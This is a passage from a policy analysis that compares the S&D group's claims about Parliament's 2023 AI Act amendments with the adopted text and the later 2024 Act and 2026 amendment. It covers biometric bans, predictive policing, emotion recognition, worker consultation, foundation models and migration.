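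The amendment defines "serious" by reference to Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lists terrorism, human trafficking, the sexual exploitation of women and children, drug and arms trafficking, money laundering, corruption, counterfeiting of means of payment, computer crime and organised crime. Murder and kidnapping are not on the list. This weakens Benifei's reply to the EPP that police looking for an abducted child could still search recordings after the crime. Under the adopted wording, they could do so if they suspected traffickers, but probably not if a parent had taken the child in a custody dispute.

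On **predictive policing**, amendment 224 banned the sale and use of AI that assesses a person's risk of offending, or predicts an offence, from profiling, personality traits, location or past crimes. The Commission had classed such systems as high-risk, which would have let police use them under conditions. Repasi had also wanted to ban software that rates neighbourhoods. The adopted text mentions location only as a characteristic of a person, so a program that uses burglary reports to predict which streets thieves will target next would probably have stayed legal.

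Under amendment 730, police could also have kept profiling people while detecting or investigating crimes, as a high-risk use. This would have been hard to distinguish from the banned practice. If software flags a shop owner as a likely money launderer, police could call this the detection of a past crime, while the shop owner's lawyer could call it a prediction based on a profile.

Amendment 226 banned **emotion recognition** in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. S&D undersold the ban in its press release, which mentions the other three settings but not workplaces, even though workers' rights were the most distinctive part of its programme. Outside those settings, emotion recognition was high-risk but legal, so a supermarket could have used cameras to infer its customers' emotions.

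The text was less clear about lie detectors. Amendments 726 and 732 kept "polygraphs and similar tools" on the high-risk list for police and border authorities, where other laws permitted them. A border agency could have argued that its software looked for deception, not emotion, so the ban did not apply.

The group left out two further bans. Amendment 217 banned biometric systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics, as Repasi had asked, and amendment 225 banned building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras.

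### Impact assessments

Amendment 413 added Article 29a, which kept much of Repasi's 2022 proposal, including the six weeks for outside bodies to respond and the rule against using a system without a plan to reduce its harms. The company or authority using the system would also have to notify the national supervisory authority and assess the system's effect on the environment.

The exemption for critical infrastructure remained, and small and medium-sized companies did not have to consult anyone. Only public authorities and the largest digital platforms had to publish a summary of their assessments, so outsiders would not have seen most private companies' results.

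The S&D Group described this as an obligation on companies and authorities "deploying an AI system", without mentioning that it applies only to high-risk systems. A bakery using a chatbot to answer customers' emails, for example, would not need to assess its effect on their rights.

### What employers would have owed their workers

In the press release, Benifei described the worker clause as "mandatory consultation of trade unions". In his later article, he described it as an obligation "to involve the trade unions in an agreement", which suggests that a union could block a system by refusing to sign.

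His first description is the accurate one. Under Article 29(5a), added by amendment 408, an employer would have to "consult workers representatives with a view to reaching an agreement" before using high-risk AI at work, and inform the affected employees. The employer would have to seek an agreement but not necessarily reach one. The rest of the press release is accurate on this point, so the article may be loosely worded.

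The clause refers to Directive 2002/14/EC, the EU's general law on informing and consulting employees. The directive defines consultation as an exchange of views and a dialogue, and entitles the representatives to a reasoned response to their opinion. An employer would therefore have to discuss the system and negotiate seriously, but could go ahead if the representatives still disagreed.

The press release was too broad in two other respects. It referred to "AI at the workplace" in general, but the clause covered only high-risk systems. It also promised a role for trade unions, but the clause referred to workers' representatives. Who these representatives are depends on national law, and in some companies they are an elected works council. The directive applies only to companies with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20, depending on the country. If the clause's reference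 to the directive carried over those thresholds, employees of many small companies would have had no right to consultation under the clause.

Suppose a logistics company with 400 warehouse workers wants to buy software that scores how fast each person works and recommends whom to promote or dismiss. Evaluating staff is on the high-risk list (Annex III, point 4(b), as changed by amendment 720). The software's maker accepts that the risk is significant, so the full rules apply.

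The company starts with the impact assessment. It finds that the software gives low scores to pregnant and disabled workers, who take more breaks, and plans to leave breaks out of the calculation. It notifies the authority and waits six weeks for comments. It also consults the workers' representatives, who demand that nobody lose their job because of a score. The company has to discuss this demand and explain its answer, but it can refuse. Before it switches the software on, it must tell the workers that they will be subject to it. It also has to tell them what kinds of decisions the software is used for and that they have a right to an explanation. Once the software is running, a trained person has to oversee it, and the company has to keep the software's logs for at least six months.

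If the software also used cameras to infer whether workers were bored, the ban on emotion recognition at work would prevent the company from using that function, even if the union agreed.

The representatives might have more power under national law. Amendment 162 let countries keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers, as Repasi had wanted. In Germany, for example, an employer already needs the works council's agreement or, failing that, a conciliation committee's ruling before introducing technology to monitor employees' performance. So the logistics company could overrule its workers in some countries, but not in its German warehouse.

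### ChatGPT, the environment and democracy

S&D also claimed to have "successfully pushed" to extend the Act to systems like ChatGPT. The extension is real. Under Article 28b, added by amendment 399, the developer of a foundation model would have to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and document those that remained;
- check its data sources for suitability and bias;
- test the model's performance, predictability and safety;
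- give companies building on the model the documentation they needed to comply with the Act;
- register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models would also have had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training. The rules covered open-source models and applied equally to small models and the most powerful ones. The co-rapporteurs' proposal of March 2023 had required external audits. In the adopted text, independent experts were only one example of how a developer might assess a model, so a company could probably have relied largely on its own tests.

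There is little evidence that S&D in particular pushed for these rules, since the press credited both co-rapporteurs. However, the duty to pass documentation on to other companies resembles an amendment that Repasi tabled before ChatGPT existed.

The group's claim that the Act now covered risks to the environment, democracy and the rule of law is only partly true. Foundation model developers had to address all of these risks, and amendment 238 allowed the Commission to add new uses to the high-risk list because of them. But amendment 234's test for whether a system already on the list was high-risk covered only health, safety and fundamental rights. Environmental harm counted only for critical infrastructure, and harm to democracy or the rule of law did not count.

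This matters for AI intended to influence elections and for the recommender systems of very large social media platforms, both of which Parliament added to the list. A platform could have argued that its recommendations posed no significant risk to anyone's rights, even if they made political debate more hostile. A regulator might well have won by replying that voting and free expression are fundamental rights, but it would have had to show harm to those rights, because harm to democracy itself would not have been enough.

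The Greens/EFA group claimed credit for the environmental gains, as it did for those on fundamental rights. Its claim on the environment is stronger than S&D's, because Euractiv named the Greens as the group behind the change for critical infrastructure.

### What the text left out

Repasi had asked Parliament to ban several uses of AI in asylum and border control. The adopted text banned emotion recognition in these areas but mostly regulated the other uses. Amendments 733 and 735 kept systems that rate the risk a traveller poses or help examine asylum applications on the high-risk list. Amendments 736 and 737 added systems for border surveillance and forecasting migration to the list. Access Now criticised Parliament for leaving migrants at the borders unprotected.

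Benifei gave a partial answer in his article. He counted the additions to the high-risk list as an achievement, and argued that the ban on live identification would make it impossible to use facial recognition against illegal immigration, because borders "clearly fall under 'public places'". This is right for an airport arrivals hall or a ferry terminal, but doubtful for a closed military zone along a border fence or a reception centre that the public cannot enter. Amendment 736 also classed border systems that recognise or identify people as high-risk, so Parliament evidently expected some of them to remain legal.

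EDRi and Access Now also criticised the rule that let companies argue that their systems were not high-risk. Under amendment 235, the national authority had to reply only if it thought the company was wrong. If an overworked authority missed the three-month deadline, the company's decision would in effect have stood, although the authority could still investigate later. Parliament added some protection by requiring the Commission to publish guidelines on which systems posed a significant risk and the authorities to report each year on the notifications they received.

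S&D did not address this criticism in its press release. Benifei came closest to replying when he admitted that the test would be "delicate" to apply.

### The 2024 Act and the 2026 amendment

Parliament's negotiators reached a deal with the Council in December 2023. Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary. Among S&D members, 129 voted for it, none voted against and one abstained. In doing so, the group's supporters of the deal accepted exceptions to the live biometric ban much like those the S&D had fought the EPP over nine months earlier. The new text, which replaced Parliament's June 2023 amendments, lets police use live identification to find missing people and certain victims, prevent terrorist attacks and locate suspects in serious crimes (European Parliament, 2024).

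The worker clause lost its main element, the duty to consult. Under Article 26(7), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers only have to inform workers and their representatives about a high-risk system. Recital 92, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92*, leaves consultation duties under other laws intact. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that countries may also adopt rules more favourable to workers. The logistics company would therefore have to tell its 400 workers about the software, and might have to consult their representatives under national law. It would no longer need to assess the effect on their rights, because the final Act requires this mainly of public bodies and companies that provide public services.

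In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). S&D held neither co-rapporteurship this time. The posts went to Renew and the EPP, whose co-rapporteur, Arba Kokalari, had voted against Parliament's text in committee in May 2023.

The amendment, published by the Council of the EU (2026), kept the existing bans and added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material. Its main effect on S&D's priorities was to delay the rules for systems on the high-risk list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same date for the employer's duty to inform workers, so the Act does not yet require the logistics company to tell its staff anything.

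The 2026 amendment moved supervision closer to what S&D had once wanted. In June 2023 Parliament proposed an AI Office independent of the Commission, but the 2024 Act placed the office inside the Commission. The amendment gives the office sole responsibility for supervising certain AI systems, including those built into very large online platforms, and the power to inspect companies' premises.

| Priority | 2024 Act | 2026 amendment |
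|---|---|---|
| Ban on live biometric identification | Covers police only, with exceptions for victims and missing people, grave threats and serious crimes (Art. 5(1)(h)) | No change |
| Limits on searching recordings | High-risk; police generally need approval, but not to identify a suspect initially (Art. 26(10)) | Delay to December 2027 |
| Ban on predictive policing | Covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits (Art. 5(1)(d)) | No change |
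| Ban on emotion recognition | Covers work and education, with medical and safety exceptions, but not police or borders (Art. 5(1)(f)) | No change |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Duty on public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance (Art. 27) | Simpler procedure; delay to December 2027 |
| Worker protection | Duty to inform, not to consult (Art. 26(7)) | Delay to December 2027 |
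| Foundation models | Documentation and copyright duties for most models; risk assessment only for those with "systemic risk" (Arts. 53 and 55) | No change to these duties |
| Environment, democracy and the rule of law | Part of the Act's stated purpose (Art. 1); election systems on the high-risk list, but not recommender systems | Delay to December 2027 for the high-risk list |
| Bans on AI in migration | No specific bans; several uses high-risk (Annex III, point 7) | Delay to December 2027 |
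| Outside check on companies that call a listed system low-risk | Entry in an EU register, but no notification for the authority to review; no exemption for systems that profile people (Art. 6(3)–(4)) | Shorter register entry, without the company's reasons |
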